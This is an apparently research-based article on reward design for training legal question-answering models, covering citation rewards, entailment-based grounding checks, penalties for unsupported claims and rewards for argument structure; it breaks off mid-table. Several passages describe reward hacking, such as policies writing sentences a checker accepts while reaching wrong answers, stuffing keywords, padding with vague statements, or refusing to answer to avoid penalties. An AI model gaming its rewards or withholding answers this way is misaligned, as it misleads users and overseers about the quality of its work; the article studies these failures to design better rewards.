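F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

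Akarajaradwong and colleagues used a gated reward, in which an answer had to pass each check to earn points from the next. An answer could earn up to 1 point for the required format, then up to 0.5 for citing no law outside the prompt, and finally up to 1 for citation F1.

Suppose the prompt for the deposit case contains ten sections of the tenancy statute, and the expected authorities are sections 12 and 13. A well-formatted answer that cites exactly those two scores 1 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.5. If it also cites an invented section 13A that excuses landlords who are in hospital, two of its three citations are right, so precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 falls only to 0.8. But the gate removes everything except the point for format, so the answer scores 1.

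The September 2025 preprint describes that rule. *Aligning LLMs for Thai Legal Question Answering with Efficient Semantic-Similarity Rewards* (Akarajaradwong, Chaksangchaichot and colleagues, 2025), the version published two months later, describes a harsher one, in which a single citation from outside the prompt sets the whole reward to 0, as does a format error.

Scoring an invented citation 1 or 0 makes no difference in some groups. If a group contains three clean answers and one with the invented section, GRPO gives the bad answer an advantage of −1.73 under either rule, because it divides by the standard deviation. The rules have different effects when every answer in the group is bad. Suppose two answers cite section 13A and two break the format. The preprint's rule scores them 1, 1, 0 and 0, before any points for the quality of the answer, so training reinforces the two that cite the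 invented section. The published rule is better because it scores them all 0, and the policy learns nothing from the question.

Under both rules, an answer that cites sections 12 and 13 earns full citation points even if it misstates what they say.

### What happened in the Thai study

The researchers trained three models of the same size. Qwen2.5 is a general multilingual model, and Typhoon2 and OpenThaiGPT1.5 are versions of it that other teams had trained further on Thai text. The baselines were each model before training and after supervised fine-tuning on the same data. Fine-tuning made three passes through the data, and GRPO made one.

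The training questions came from 35 Thai financial laws. The general test, NitiBench-CCL, covers the same laws, and each of its questions has one relevant section. The tax test, NitiBench-Tax, consists of real rulings by the Thai Revenue Department, which rely on 2.62 sections on average and have reference answers about eight times as long as those in the general test. The table gives citation F1, averaged over three runs. In one GRPO column, the reward scored answer quality by similarity to a reference answer, and in the other it used a model grader.

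| Test | Model | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | GRPO, similarity reward | GRPO, grader reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Qwen2.5 | 0.410 | 0.569 | 0.715 | 0.680 |
| General | Typhoon2 | 0.360 | 0.574 | 0.683 | 0.651 |
| General | OpenThaiGPT1.5 | 0.430 | 0.561 | 0.702 | 0.720 |
| Tax | Qwen2.5 | 0.211 | 0.098 | 0.156 | 0.168 |
| Tax | Typhoon2 | 0.127 | 0.107 | 0.211 | 0.204 |
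| Tax | OpenThaiGPT1.5 | 0.185 | 0.104 | 0.248 | 0.209 |

On the general test, GRPO beat supervised fine-tuning for every model, and two of the trained models slightly outscored GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024, which scored 0.714. On the tax test, supervised fine-tuning made all three models worse, while GRPO improved the two Thai models but made Qwen2.5 worse. Akarajaradwong and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to give good answers it could already produce, and that the Thai models had more of those to begin with, but this is a guess because only three models were tested.

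Retrieval limited these scores, because a policy can't choose a section that the search failed to put in the prompt. The researchers calculated the highest possible F1 as 0.922 on the general test and 0.481 on the tax test. GPT-4o scored 0.438 on the tax test, close to the maximum, so it would mainly need a better search to improve. The best small model reached about half the maximum, so a better search alone would not be enough. Its low score may be partly due to the training prompts, which the researchers made sure contained the right sections. The policies therefore had no practice with prompts that lacked them, and the tax test's low maximum means that such prompts were common there.

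Rewarding citations alone did not work well. The researchers trained one version of OpenThaiGPT1.5 without any reward for answer quality. On the general test, its citation F1 rose to 0.670, less than with either answer reward. Coverage, a score for how much of the reference answer a response contains, fell slightly, from 0.556 to 0.548. Consistency, the share of responses that do not contradict the reference, also fell slightly, from 0.823 to 0.804. Adding the similarity reward in training instead raised them to 0.721 and 0.855. On the tax test, the version trained without an answer reward cited slightly worse than the untrained model.

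Moving the citation block ahead of the answer lowered OpenThaiGPT1.5's F1 on the general test from 0.702 to 0.655. Writing the answer first may help the policy identify which sections it has used, but nobody tested this.

### A cheap answer reward and an expensive one

The policy needs some reward for the answer itself, so the cost of that reward matters. The similarity reward used a small model, BGE-M3, to embed the policy's answer and the reference answer, and was higher the closer the two embeddings were. The grader reward used Qwen2.5-72B, which is ten times the size of the policy, to score coverage and contradiction. Training took 104 GPU-hours with the similarity reward and 264 with the grader, or about $85 and $216 at April 2025 rental prices. The grader also needed a second GPU to itself.

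On the general test, the similarity reward produced higher coverage than the grader for all three models, while the grader produced higher consistency. The researchers conclude that the grader's benefits transfer better to tax rulings, but their figures support this only weakly. The average of citation F1, coverage and consistency was higher with the grader for Typhoon2 (0.389 against 0.356) and OpenThaiGPT1.5 (0.378 against 0.366), but slightly lower for Qwen2.5. OpenThaiGPT1.5 had better citations and consistency with the similarity reward. The tax scores varied a good deal from run to run.

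A separate analysis gives a better reason to distrust similarity on hard questions. Answers closer to the reference tended to get higher coverage scores from the grader on the general test, but not on the tax test. One tax question was whether a state agency owed stamp duty on a research funding agreement. The correct analysis first classifies the agreement as a contract for work, which makes it taxable, and then finds that the agency's commercial activities rule out the usual exemption for government bodies. The policy trained with the similarity reward skipped the classification and answered that the agency was exempt. The policy trained with the grader got it right. Both failed on a related question that required recognising a memorandum of understanding as a contract for work.

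Adding the two answer rewards together worsened results. For OpenThaiGPT1.5 on the general test, coverage was 0.611, lower than with either reward alone. The researchers tried only an unweighted sum.

### Correct citations that score as wrong

A list of expected authorities works best when only one source states the rule, which is often true of statutes but often not of case law. Lee, On and colleagues (2025), who describe the Korean dataset of disputed issues in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, found at least 25 Supreme Court case identifiers in it for the same rule, about which claims a creditor can protect by having a debtor's fraudulent transfer of property revoked. Each judgment cited only one or two of them.

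Suppose the expected list contains two of those 25 decisions. If a policy cites one of the other 23, it states the law correctly but gets an F1 of 0. If it picked one of the 25 uniformly at random, this would happen 92% of the time. Citing all 25 would raise F1 only to about 0.15, because precision would be 2/25. The reward would mostly teach the policy which decisions Korean judges habitually cite. Lee and colleagues left citation accuracy out of their scoring for this reason. They considered it infeasible to check instead that each cited decision exists and is relevant, because Korean judgments are not freely available to the public.

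American data would raise the same difficulty. *LegalCiteBench* (2026) takes its expected citations from 1,000 real court opinions, and in one task a model is given some of an opinion's citations and has to supply the rest. Using real citations is an advantage over using labels written by a model. However, a reward based on matching them would penalise a model for citing an equivalent precedent that the judge didn't choose.

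One fix is to list sets of interchangeable decisions. If four decisions hold that recovery from surgery can be a reasonable excuse for returning a deposit late, the reward could count that point as covered when the answer cites any of them, and ignore any extra citations. Lawyers would have to build and update the sets. They would also have to decide when two decisions are equivalent, since a supreme court's statement of a rule carries more weight than a trial court's.

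Database checks sometimes reject real citations, and a strict gate makes those errors more harmful. If a lookup wrongly rejects 2% of real citations, an answer with ten real citations has an 18% chance of at least one false rejection, which would reduce its whole reward to zero under the published Thai rule. A trainer could instead give zero only when the database contradicts a citation, such as when the page number belongs to a different case, and withhold just the citation points when the lookup finds nothing. Invented citations that match nothing in the database would then receive a lighter penalty.

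### Case law as a training signal

Most of the rewards described so far check statutes. In 2026, several teams brought case law or legal search into training, usually by rewarding a model for how it searches. *Legal-R1* (2026) uses one model to search for statutes and precedents and another to write the answer from what the first finds. The search model first imitates example searches by a stronger model. GRPO then trains it with a reward that compares its searches with the example and the result with a reference answer, so a good search that takes a different route may score badly.

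*LegalEvolver* (2026) aims to judge a search by more than its final result. It compares successful and failed attempts at the same case, derives written criteria from the differences, and rewards queries that address the legal issue still in doubt. In *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026), a search model with seven billion parameters scores a point on a legal advice question only if a model grader accepts both the answer and its legal basis.

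Training rewards that simply look up every cited case are harder to find. The companies that own large case databases are well placed to build them. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw. The model's reinforcement learning on long research tasks included rewards for faithful use of sources and accurate citation. The large version scored 88.9% on a test of legal research, compared with 87.3% for the open model it started from. On a benchmark of legal tasks for AI agents, it scored 85.7%, compared with 70.6% for the open model. The training also changed much else, so these gains can't be credited to the citation rewards.

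*Legal Research Bench* (2026) is a test whose scoring could be used almost unchanged as a training reward. A model searches the web and CourtListener, and its answer counts as correct only if it gives the required legal answer and the authorities it cites pass a check. With this reward, a weak policy would often fail every attempt at a question and so learn nothing from it. Partial points for real citations would help, as long as an answer that also cites an invented case gets none of them.

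## Rewards that penalise claims the sources do not support

In the deposit case, a citation reward can give full marks to an answer that cites the right sections but misstates them. To penalise the mistake, a program has to compare each statement with the statute's wording. An entailment check does this by testing whether a passage, if true, makes a given claim true.

### From an answer to a score

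First, a program, usually a language model, splits the answer into claims, which are short statements that can each be true or false on their own. "The landlord paid 15 days late, so section 13 doubles the debt" becomes one claim about the date and one about the section. *L-MARS* (2025), a legal search system, instructs its model to skip rhetoric, restatements of the question and conclusions. A reward that copied this instruction would not score conclusions such as "the landlord owes nothing more", which are the most important sentences in many answers.

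The program then finds a passage for each claim, either by fetching the source the answer cites or by searching the documents in the prompt. *L-MARS* compares a claim only with its cited source, even if another retrieved document would support it. This suits legal writing, where a true statement that cites the wrong authority is still unsupported.

The next step is the entailment check. A typical entailment model takes a passage and a claim and returns the probabilities that the passage entails the claim, contradicts it, or does neither. Some systems prompt a general language model instead. *CLAIMGATE* (2026), which checks spoken legal and medical claims, has a small model restate the claim as a plain rule, keeping every "not", "only" and number. The model must also quote the deciding words of the statute when it gives its verdict.

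Finally, the program turns the verdicts into a score. It can use the share of claims that passed, subtract a penalty for each failure, or give zero to any answer with a failed claim. The trainer also has to decide how to treat claims that the passage neither entails nor contradicts. If the reward penalises only contradictions, an answer can cite an invented section 13A without penalty as long as no document in the collection conflicts with it. A reward for legal text should therefore penalise missing support as well.

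### Where the check fails on legal text

Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law*, measured how well these steps work. They used an open tool, RefChecker, to split 152 answers about the EU's data protection regulation (GDPR) and Luxembourg's civil code into 968 claims. A legal expert accepted 87% of the claims as valid. (The paper also gives a figure of 98%, calculated from fewer claims.)

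The entailment check was less reliable. When the tool marked a claim as supported, the expert agreed 85% of the time for the GDPR and 89% for the civil code. The tool missed 27% of the supported claims for the GDPR and 18% for the civil code. It caught only 9 of the 31 contradictions the expert found, and raised about 60 false alarms. The study relied on one expert, and it used a 2023 version of GPT-4, so current models probably do better. *GANDR* (2026), a more recent system that audits legal answers claim by claim, reports an F1 of 0.84 for its verdicts, on tests that supply the relevant text with each question.

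Exceptions are an obvious source of error. The claim "section 13 doubles the debt of any landlord who pays late" ignores the exception for a reasonable excuse but repeats most of the section's words, so a checker may pass it. *Cross-Lingual Legal QA for Vietnamese Labour Law* (2026) describes a system that flags a claim if the cited article contains words like "except" or "must not" and the claim ignores them. The system doesn't correct flagged claims, because a rewrite might replace one distortion with another. A trainer could just subtract points for them, though the rule would probably also flag some correct claims to which the exception makes no difference.

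Cross-references cause trouble because the passage may depend on sections the checker doesn't see. If section 2 defines "deposit" and section 20 exempts student housing, a checker that receives only section 13 can't tell whether the claim is right. *CLAIMGATE* shows its checker the rest of the section around a retrieved subsection, up to 220 words. This adds nearby definitions but not those elsewhere in the statute. A program could also fetch every section that the passage mentions, but it would still miss section 20 if section 13 doesn't refer to it.

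A claim can match the text of a court decision and still misstate the law. Suppose a court excused a landlord who was in hospital and remarked that a landlord on holiday would have had no excuse. The remark was not needed to decide the case, so it doesn't bind later courts. But an entailment check would probably pass the claim "the court held that a holiday is no excuse", because it closely matches the opinion. *CaseFacts* (2026), a benchmark for checking general legal claims, gives the checker a summary of a case's facts, legal question and conclusion. A reward that checked claims against such summaries would exclude most passing remarks, as long as the summaries were accurate.

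Some correct claims follow only from several sources together. For example, the conclusion that the landlord owes another 1,000 follows from section 12, section 13, a bank statement and some arithmetic. A checker that takes one passage at a time will find that none of them entails the claim, so the reward will penalise a correct conclusion. If all the passages are joined, the text may exceed the checker's input limit, or the checker may miss the relevant sentence. *GANDR* does not cover memos that draw on several sources and leaves them to future work. A partial fix would be to check the conclusion against the claims that have already passed.

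### EvidenceRL

In *EvidenceRL*, Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026) used an entailment check as a training reward for law and for diagnosing heart disease. The legal data came from American bar exam questions set between 1972 and 1998. Each question has a set of facts, four possible answers and a passage of law that supports the right one. There were 954 training questions and, according to the paper, 173 test questions.

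The policy had to give a letter and its reasoning. The researchers trained four models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, using GRPO with eight answers per question. The reward was

reward = format + correctness + 2 × grounding

Format was 1 if the answer had the required structure, and correctness was 1 if the letter was right. For grounding, a program split the reasoning into sentences and compared each with the supporting passage:

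sentence score = P(passage entails sentence) − P(passage contradicts sentence)

It then averaged these scores and rescaled the average from [−1, 1] to [0, 1]. If three sentences score 0.9, 0.1 and −0.4, the average is 0.2, which becomes 0.6. If the answer also has the right format and letter, its total reward is 1 + 1 + 1.2 = 3.2.

This design may favour restating the law over applying it. A sentence that applies a rule to the facts of the question is likely to score near zero, because the passage of law doesn't contain those facts. A right answer made up of such sentences would earn 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, and a wrong answer that only paraphrased the passage could earn the same total from 1 + 0 + 2. The researchers used a general-purpose entailment model because they found no public model for law, and it could take only 512 tokens at a time.

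The table shows the test results before and after training. An answer counts as grounded if its strongest score, whether for support or contradiction, is above 0.5. The paper does not list the percentage of answers that are wrong but grounded, which is 100% minus the total of its other categories.

| Model | Right | Right and grounded | Wrong but grounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42.7% → 50.4% | 13.7% → 26.5% | 15.4% → 20.5% |
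| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3% → 60.7% | 18.8% → 41.0% | 6.8% → 22.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 47.9% → 48.7% | 19.7% → 26.5% | 18.8% → 21.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 60.7% → 60.7% | 22.2% → 37.6% | 17.1% → 23.1% |

In the paper's headline result, the share of Llama-3.1-8B's right answers that were grounded, which the paper calls faithfulness, rose from 32.8% to 67.6%. "Lucky guesses", right answers with reasoning that the passage contradicts, fell from 12.8% to 4.3% of all answers. (The paper's text has 43.3%, apparently a misprint.) Wrong answers with contradicted reasoning fell from 10.3% to 6.0%, though for Gemma-3-12B they rose slightly.

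Accuracy barely changed. The margins of error are about nine points either way, and the published percentages fit a test of 117 questions better than one of 173. If there were 117, Llama-3.1-8B answered four more questions correctly after training. Most of its sentences still had weak support. Its average grounding score rose from −1.7 to 18.9 on a scale from −100 to 100.

The most worrying change is in the last column of the table, where the share of wrong answers that had grounded reasoning rose in all four models. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 16% before training to 56% afterwards. The reward seems to have taught the policy to write sentences that the entailment model accepts, whether or not they lead to the right answer. Tamo and colleagues warn that well-cited reasoning can look authoritative when its conclusion is wrong.

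The legal results also don't show which part of the reward caused the improvement, because the only comparison is with untrained models. The researchers tested removing parts of the reward only on the heart disease data. There, training Llama-3.2-3B on format and correctness alone raised its grounding score from 0.453 to 0.564, and adding the grounding reward raised it to 0.770. Its diagnostic F1 score rose from 0.370 to 0.575 with the simpler reward, but only to 0.545 with the full one. The two Gemma models in this comparison also scored higher on grounding with the full reward than with the simpler one, and three to five points lower on F1.

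Another comparison used preference training based only on grounding, with no reward for correct diagnoses. It raised the faithfulness of Llama-3.2-3B from 72.5% to 82.2%, but diagnostic F1 only from 0.370 to 0.387.

The researchers also rescored the medical answers with a second entailment model, in case the policies had learned to exploit quirks of the one used in training. Faithfulness still improved by 1.0 to 15.5 points. They do not report this test for the legal answers.

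### How large the penalty should be

Suppose a reward gives +1 for a supported claim, −L for an unsupported one and 0 for silence. If a claim has a chance p of being supported, stating it earns on average

p − (1 − p) × L

If a supported claim earns 1 point and an unsupported claim loses L points, a claim with probability p of being supported has an expected reward of p − L(1 − p). This is positive only if p is greater than L/(1 + L), which is 0.8 when L = 4. Training tends to make claims below this threshold rarer, even though the policy does not calculate these probabilities.

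An answer to the deposit question might make three claims: that the landlord paid late, that section 13 doubles the debt, and that a court has held that a short hospital stay is no excuse. Suppose the probabilities that the sources support these claims are 0.95, 0.85 and 0.60. With L = 4, their average rewards are 0.75, 0.25 and −1, so training discourages the claim about the excuse. But the tenant gets nothing more if the landlord had an excuse, so an answer that doesn't address the excuse is incomplete.

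To prevent this, the trainer can add a payment c for addressing a required element of the argument. Stating the claim now pays if p − (1 − p) × L + c is positive, which means that p must exceed

(L − c)/(1 + L)

With L = 4 and c = 2, the threshold for that element falls to 0.4. The expected reward for the claim about the excuse rises to −1 + 2 = 1, so training restores the claim despite its 40% chance of being unsupported. Any c above 1 would restore it. If the three claims fail independently, the chance that the whole answer is free of unsupported claims drops from 81% to 48%. At c = 4 the threshold reaches zero, and the policy gains by writing almost anything about the element.

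This reward works better if a cautious statement can also earn it. The answer could say that the hospital stay might be an excuse and that no decision in the file settles the point. If that statement has a 0.95 chance of being supported, its expected reward is 0.75 + 2 = 2.75, compared with 1 for the flat claim. The checker would have to verify that the file leaves the point open, because otherwise the policy could earn the reward by using the same hedge everywhere.

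The table compares the average scores of a one-claim, two-claim and three-claim answer under four scoring rules.

| Scoring rule | Late payment only | Late payment and doubling | All three claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of claims supported | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 1 if every claim is supported, otherwise 0 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| +1 or −4 for each claim | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| +1 or −4 for each claim, plus 2 for addressing the excuse | 0.75 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

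The top two rules both favour the answer with a single claim. When the score is the share of supported claims, an extra claim raises the expected score only if it is more likely to be supported than the average of the others. This becomes harder as the other claims become better supported.

The value of L depends on how confident a model should be before it makes a claim. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the same rule in reverse. If a model should answer only when its confidence is above t, the penalty for a wrong answer should be t/(1 − t), which is 1 for a threshold of 0.5 and 9 for a threshold of 0.9. They propose putting the threshold in test prompts, so that the same model can answer more or less cautiously depending on the task. A trainer could do the same, with a high threshold for a court filing and a low one for a list of arguments worth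 researching.

Ideally the penalty would reflect the harm an error does. Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical because the harm varies with the user and the task, but a rough estimate is still possible. If an unsupported claim in a brief does nine times as much harm as a supported one does good, the penalty L should be about 9.

The checker's errors limit how large L can be. Suppose every claim that the checker doesn't mark as supported receives the penalty. In the test by Das and colleagues, the checker recognised 73.4% of the supported claims about the GDPR. With L = 4, a claim that is certain to be supported would then receive an average reward of 0.734 − 4 × 0.266, or about −0.33, and the policy would score best by writing nothing. If the checker recognises a share a of supported claims, such a claim has a positive average reward only when L is below a/(1 − a). That limit is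 about 2.8 for the GDPR and 4.7 for the civil code. A penalty of 9 requires a checker that recognises more than 90% of supported claims.

### Shorter, vaguer and less relevant answers

The easiest way for a model to avoid a penalty for unsupported claims is to not answer, and one policy trained on legal text stopped answering altogether. Most of the evidence on this problem comes from general questions rather than legal ones.

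Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, trained two models with a reward of 1 if every factual sentence in the answer had support and 0 otherwise. In Qwen3-4B, the share of fully supported answers rose from 21% to 41%, but coverage of the points a good answer should include fell from 46% to 33%, and the average number of factual claims fell from 16.0 to 11.7. Both fell further in an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, coverage from 36% to 16% and claims from 19.4 to 8.6. In early runs, the DeepSeek model's answers shrank so quickly that the researchers had to set a fixed penalty for answers too short to judge.

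Their remedy resembles the payment c. Language models wrote a list of required and optional points for each question, and the new reward was

0.5 × (every sentence has support) + 0.4 × coverage + 0.1 × (better than the untrained model's answer)

With this reward, both models beat their untrained versions on support and coverage. Qwen3-4B reached 27% support and 50% coverage, and the DeepSeek model reached 38% and 46%. Rewarding coverage alone raised coverage further but cut the share of fully supported answers to 10% for Qwen3-4B and 15% for the DeepSeek model.

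The combined reward penalises only the first unsupported sentence in an answer, a weakness that would matter in law. That sentence lowers the reward by 0.5, while covering one more point on a question with four required points raises it by 0.08. In an otherwise clean answer, attempting another point therefore raises the expected reward only if the new sentence has more than an 84% chance of being supported. Once one sentence has failed, attempting another point raises the expected reward however doubtful the new sentence is. Penalising each unsupported claim separately would avoid this.

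*Eat Your Precision* (2026) reports that rewards for coverage make answers longer and add unnecessary or false content. Its alternative reward also requires each part of an answer to be necessary and correct. On a set of medical questions, answers from a model trained for coverage alone won 10.6% of comparisons with the untrained model's answers, while answers from a model trained with the alternative won 68.0%.

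A policy can also fill its answers with safe but useless statements. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, describe a model that was asked who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed facts about immigration law. A policy trained on legal text could do the same by reciting settled rules.

Their reward has three parts, where T is the number of claims in an answer and F the number with support:

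F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a grader prefers the answer to the untrained model's)

The first part measures accuracy, the second measures detail, and the third measures relevance and general quality. The weights λ and μ set how much the last two count. The table shows the results of training Llama-3.1-8B with different combinations. The last column is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred each version to the untrained model.

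| Reward | Claims with support | Supported claims per answer | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, with a high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The accuracy reward didn't reduce the number of supported claims here, although the researchers report that training for accuracy alone can make answers much shorter. Adding the reward for detail produced the best scores on both factual measures but the worst answers, because the model added general statements that had little to do with the question.

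*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler reward, which is 0 if retrieved web pages contradict anything in the answer and 1 otherwise. When Qwen3-8B wrote biographies after this training, it made 13.6 claims per answer instead of 30.0, almost entirely because it made fewer false ones. The number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6. Rewarding the share of supported claims instead made the text vaguer and lowered the model's score on a test of general helpfulness from 54.7 to 42.2. With the simpler reward, the score was 53.9.

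This reward gives an empty answer full marks because an empty answer contradicts nothing. The penalty for drifting from the original model keeps the policy from giving such answers. When Chen, Asai and colleagues set the weight of that penalty too low, the model produced very short, uninformative answers, and tripling the weight solved the problem. The reward also ignores claims that the sources neither support nor contradict, so a legal version would need a stricter check.

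It is unclear how reliable these gains are. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five training methods and compared them on the same model and tests. Apart from two results on long answers, none significantly improved on the untrained model. The five included the three-part reward but not the binary one. They trained with the three-part reward for only a tenth of the original steps, so its failure is weak evidence against the full method. But 36% of the biographies produced by the resulting model contained supported claims that were irrelevant to the prompt, the problem the relevance term was meant to solve.

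Another of the five, KnowRL, gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer. Answering therefore earns more on average than declining only if the chance of being right is above two-thirds. In several of the reruns by Amatya and colleagues, the model ended up refusing to answer. The version that KnowRL's developers released declined most questions on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, but its score still rose because the scoring excluded refusals.

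Some newer work tries to separate useful caution from mere silence. *TruthRL* rewards correct answers, penalises false ones and accepts "I don't know". It reports fewer wrong answers while accuracy stays strong. *Beyond Precision* (2026) measures what an answer leaves out and weights each missing fact by its relevance and importance. A legal reward could set the term c in the same way, making it large for discussing the landlord's excuse and small or zero for mentioning the date of the lease.

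## Rewards for the structure of a legal argument

An answer can cite the right sections, describe them accurately and cover every issue, and still reach a conclusion that doesn't follow. An entailment check compares each claim with the sources separately, so it can pass every premise of an invalid argument. Several research teams have therefore tried to reward the steps of an argument or the links between them. Most of their rewards apply one general pattern to all cases of the same type, so lawyers don't have to write criteria for each case.

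### The legal syllogism

The basic pattern is the syllogism. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SyLeR*, describe a major premise that states a legal rule, a minor premise that states the facts, and a conclusion drawn from the two. For the deposit case, a syllogism might run:

- Major premise: a landlord who returns a deposit late without a reasonable excuse owes double.
- Minor premise: this landlord returned the deposit 15 days late and had no reasonable excuse.
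- Conclusion: this landlord owes double.

The argument is valid because the conclusion must be true if both premises are true, but validity doesn't make the premises true. The landlord's lawyer would accept the logic and dispute the second half of the minor premise, which needs its own argument.

Law students learn a longer form, IRAC, that allows for this. *L-MAD* (2026), a study of debates between language models on legal questions, describes its four stages. The writer identifies the issue, finds the governing rule, applies the rule to the facts and states the conclusion. In the deposit case, the issue is whether a hospital stay is a reasonable excuse, and the writer has to give reasons at the application stage.

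Training a model to write in IRAC form can improve its exam results. *Unlocking LLM Legal Reasoning with IRAC-Constrained Chain-of-Thought*, from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, first trained Qwen2.5-7B to imitate IRAC answers by a stronger model, then rewarded it for following the structure. Its accuracy on American bar exam questions rose from 47.9% to 58.1%. The researchers attribute the gain to IRAC rather than to step-by-step reasoning in general. They also conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck, but accuracy reached only 61.5% when they gave the model the correct passage of law, so finding the law was not the only problem. Exam accuracy doesn't measure whether the written arguments were valid.

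### Scoring premises by similarity

SyLeR has a separate score for each part of the syllogism. A search first retrieves one statute and three past cases. If the policy's answer is not a syllogism, the reward is 0. Otherwise it is

½ × sim(major premise, statute) + ½ × average sim(major premise, each case) + sim(minor premise, question) + overlap(conclusion, reference answer)

Here sim is the similarity between two embeddings, and overlap measures shared words and phrases.

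Zhang, Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B on two sets of 100 Chinese questions, one from the national bar exam and one from a legal advice website. GPT-4o wrote ten example syllogisms for each question, and Qwen2-7B learned to imitate these before reinforcement learning. The researchers then tested it on 500 questions of each kind and scored its answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how closely the wording matches a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

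| Training | Exam questions | Website questions |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 27.2 | 19.0 |
| Plus a reward for the conclusion | 27.5 | 19.8 |
| Plus rewards for the premises | 29.6 | 21.1 |

Most of the gain from reinforcement learning disappeared without the premise rewards. Three law graduates rated answers to 50 website questions and gave the full system 4.59 out of 5 for logic, against 4.26 for the best fine-tuned rival. They did not rate a version without the premise rewards, so the ratings don't show that those rewards improved the logic.

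None of the reward terms tests whether the argument is valid. The minor premise can score well by repeating the question, and the major premise by copying the statute, even if the search found the wrong statute. Word overlap is also a poor test of the conclusion. If the reference is "The landlord owes the tenant another 1,000", the wrong answer "The landlord does not owe the tenant another 1,000" contains six of its seven words, while the correct answer "Double the deposit is due, so 1,000 remains unpaid" contains only two.

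Like any reward for similarity to a reference answer, SyLeR's reward favours answers that take the same side as the reference. SyLeR limits this problem by comparing only the conclusion with the reference, and the ten example syllogisms show the policy several ways to reach that conclusion.

### Checking that the necessary steps appear

Some legal calculations follow a fixed procedure, so a trainer can list the steps in advance. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Legal Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, did this for three kinds of Chinese compensation claim, over lost jobs, work injuries and traffic accidents. For a traffic accident, the answer had to mention liability, insurance and the calculation of compensation. The reward for their model, LexPam, was

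correct amount + 0.1 × format + 0.1 × share of the required keywords in the answer

The policy had only 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-4o extracted the 2,965 training questions from real cases, and people with legal training partly checked them. Before training, the policy gave the right amount for 18.8% of test questions, averaged over the three kinds of claim. Rewards for the amount and format raised this to 50.8%, and adding the keyword reward raised it to 57.4%. Training in two stages, with the keyword reward used only for questions that a larger model had failed, gave 60.7%.

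The keyword reward clearly helped with the calculations, perhaps because a policy that writes "insurance" is more likely to apply the insurance limit. But it measures only whether words appear, so the sentence "Liability, insurance and the calculation of compensation are all relevant here" earns the full procedure score without any reasoning.

The keyword reward has a small weight, so no number of keywords can make up for a wrong amount. The small weight doesn't help when every answer in a group is wrong. If all four also have the same format, the keywords alone decide which ones training reinforces. This probably happened often in the second stage, which trained a small policy on questions that a larger model couldn't answer.

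*Repair Before Reinforce* (2026) offers a simple fix. It trains models to answer questions from knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as links between things. Like LexPam's keyword reward, its reward measures how many expected terms appear in the reasoning, but it gives credit for them only when the final answer is correct. LexPam could use the same rule, but its keyword reward would then give no guidance on questions the policy always gets wrong.

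Other rewards depend on the content of the reasoning steps. Chen and colleagues encouraged LexPro to show its working when it totals the value of stolen goods. The model counts the robberies, lists what the thief took in each, values every item and adds up the values. A program could compare each step with the case file. *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (2026) rewards a model for identifying the factors that affect a sentence, such as the amount at stake and the defendant's attitude toward confessing, because a correct prediction can rest on wrong reasoning. A model grader scores the list of factors. Both methods check more than keywords, but a model can still list every factor and then ignore them in its conclusion.

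### Consistency between facts, statute, charge and sentence

Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JPO*, tried to reward the links between steps. Their models predict the outcome of Chinese criminal cases in four stages: extracting the facts, finding the statute, determining the charge and predicting the sentence. The reward is

0.75 × outcome + 0.0625 × structure + 0.1875 × consistency

The outcome term covers format and agreement with the court on the statutory articles, the charge and the sentence. The structure term adds up, for each stage that appears in the answer,

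weight × min(log(1 + η × length / target length), 1)

This term rewards having four stages with enough words in each. If η is 1, a stage of the target length earns 69% of its points, and its score keeps rising until it is about 1.7 times that length. The cap at 1 keeps the policy from padding without limit, and the term's weight is small.

The consistency term averages three scores. The first uses a simple statistical model, trained on past cases, to estimate how likely the cited articles are given the words in the facts. The second takes points from a table (2 if an article directly governs the charge, 1 if it is indirectly relevant and 0 if it is unrelated) and divides them by the maximum. The third measures how typical the sentence is for the charge.

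These scores can catch a theft charge based on the article for injury, but they can't catch a bad argument, because the argument isn't used to calculate them. The program takes the articles, charge and sentence from a block at the end of the answer, and the first score uses the facts in the prompt, not the ones the policy extracted. In principle, four stages of irrelevant text followed by a correct final block would get full marks for structure and do well on consistency. The third score also favours average sentences, even where unusual facts call for a light one.

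Kang and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They first trained each one to imitate about 240,000 examples containing reasoning written by a 72-billion-parameter model, then used reinforcement learning on 9,691 cases. The table shows results for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 20,396 test cases. All scores range from 0 to 1.

| Training | Articles (F1) | Charges (F1) | Sentence | Answers with all four stages |
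|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.873 | 0.847 | 0.391 | 0.895 |
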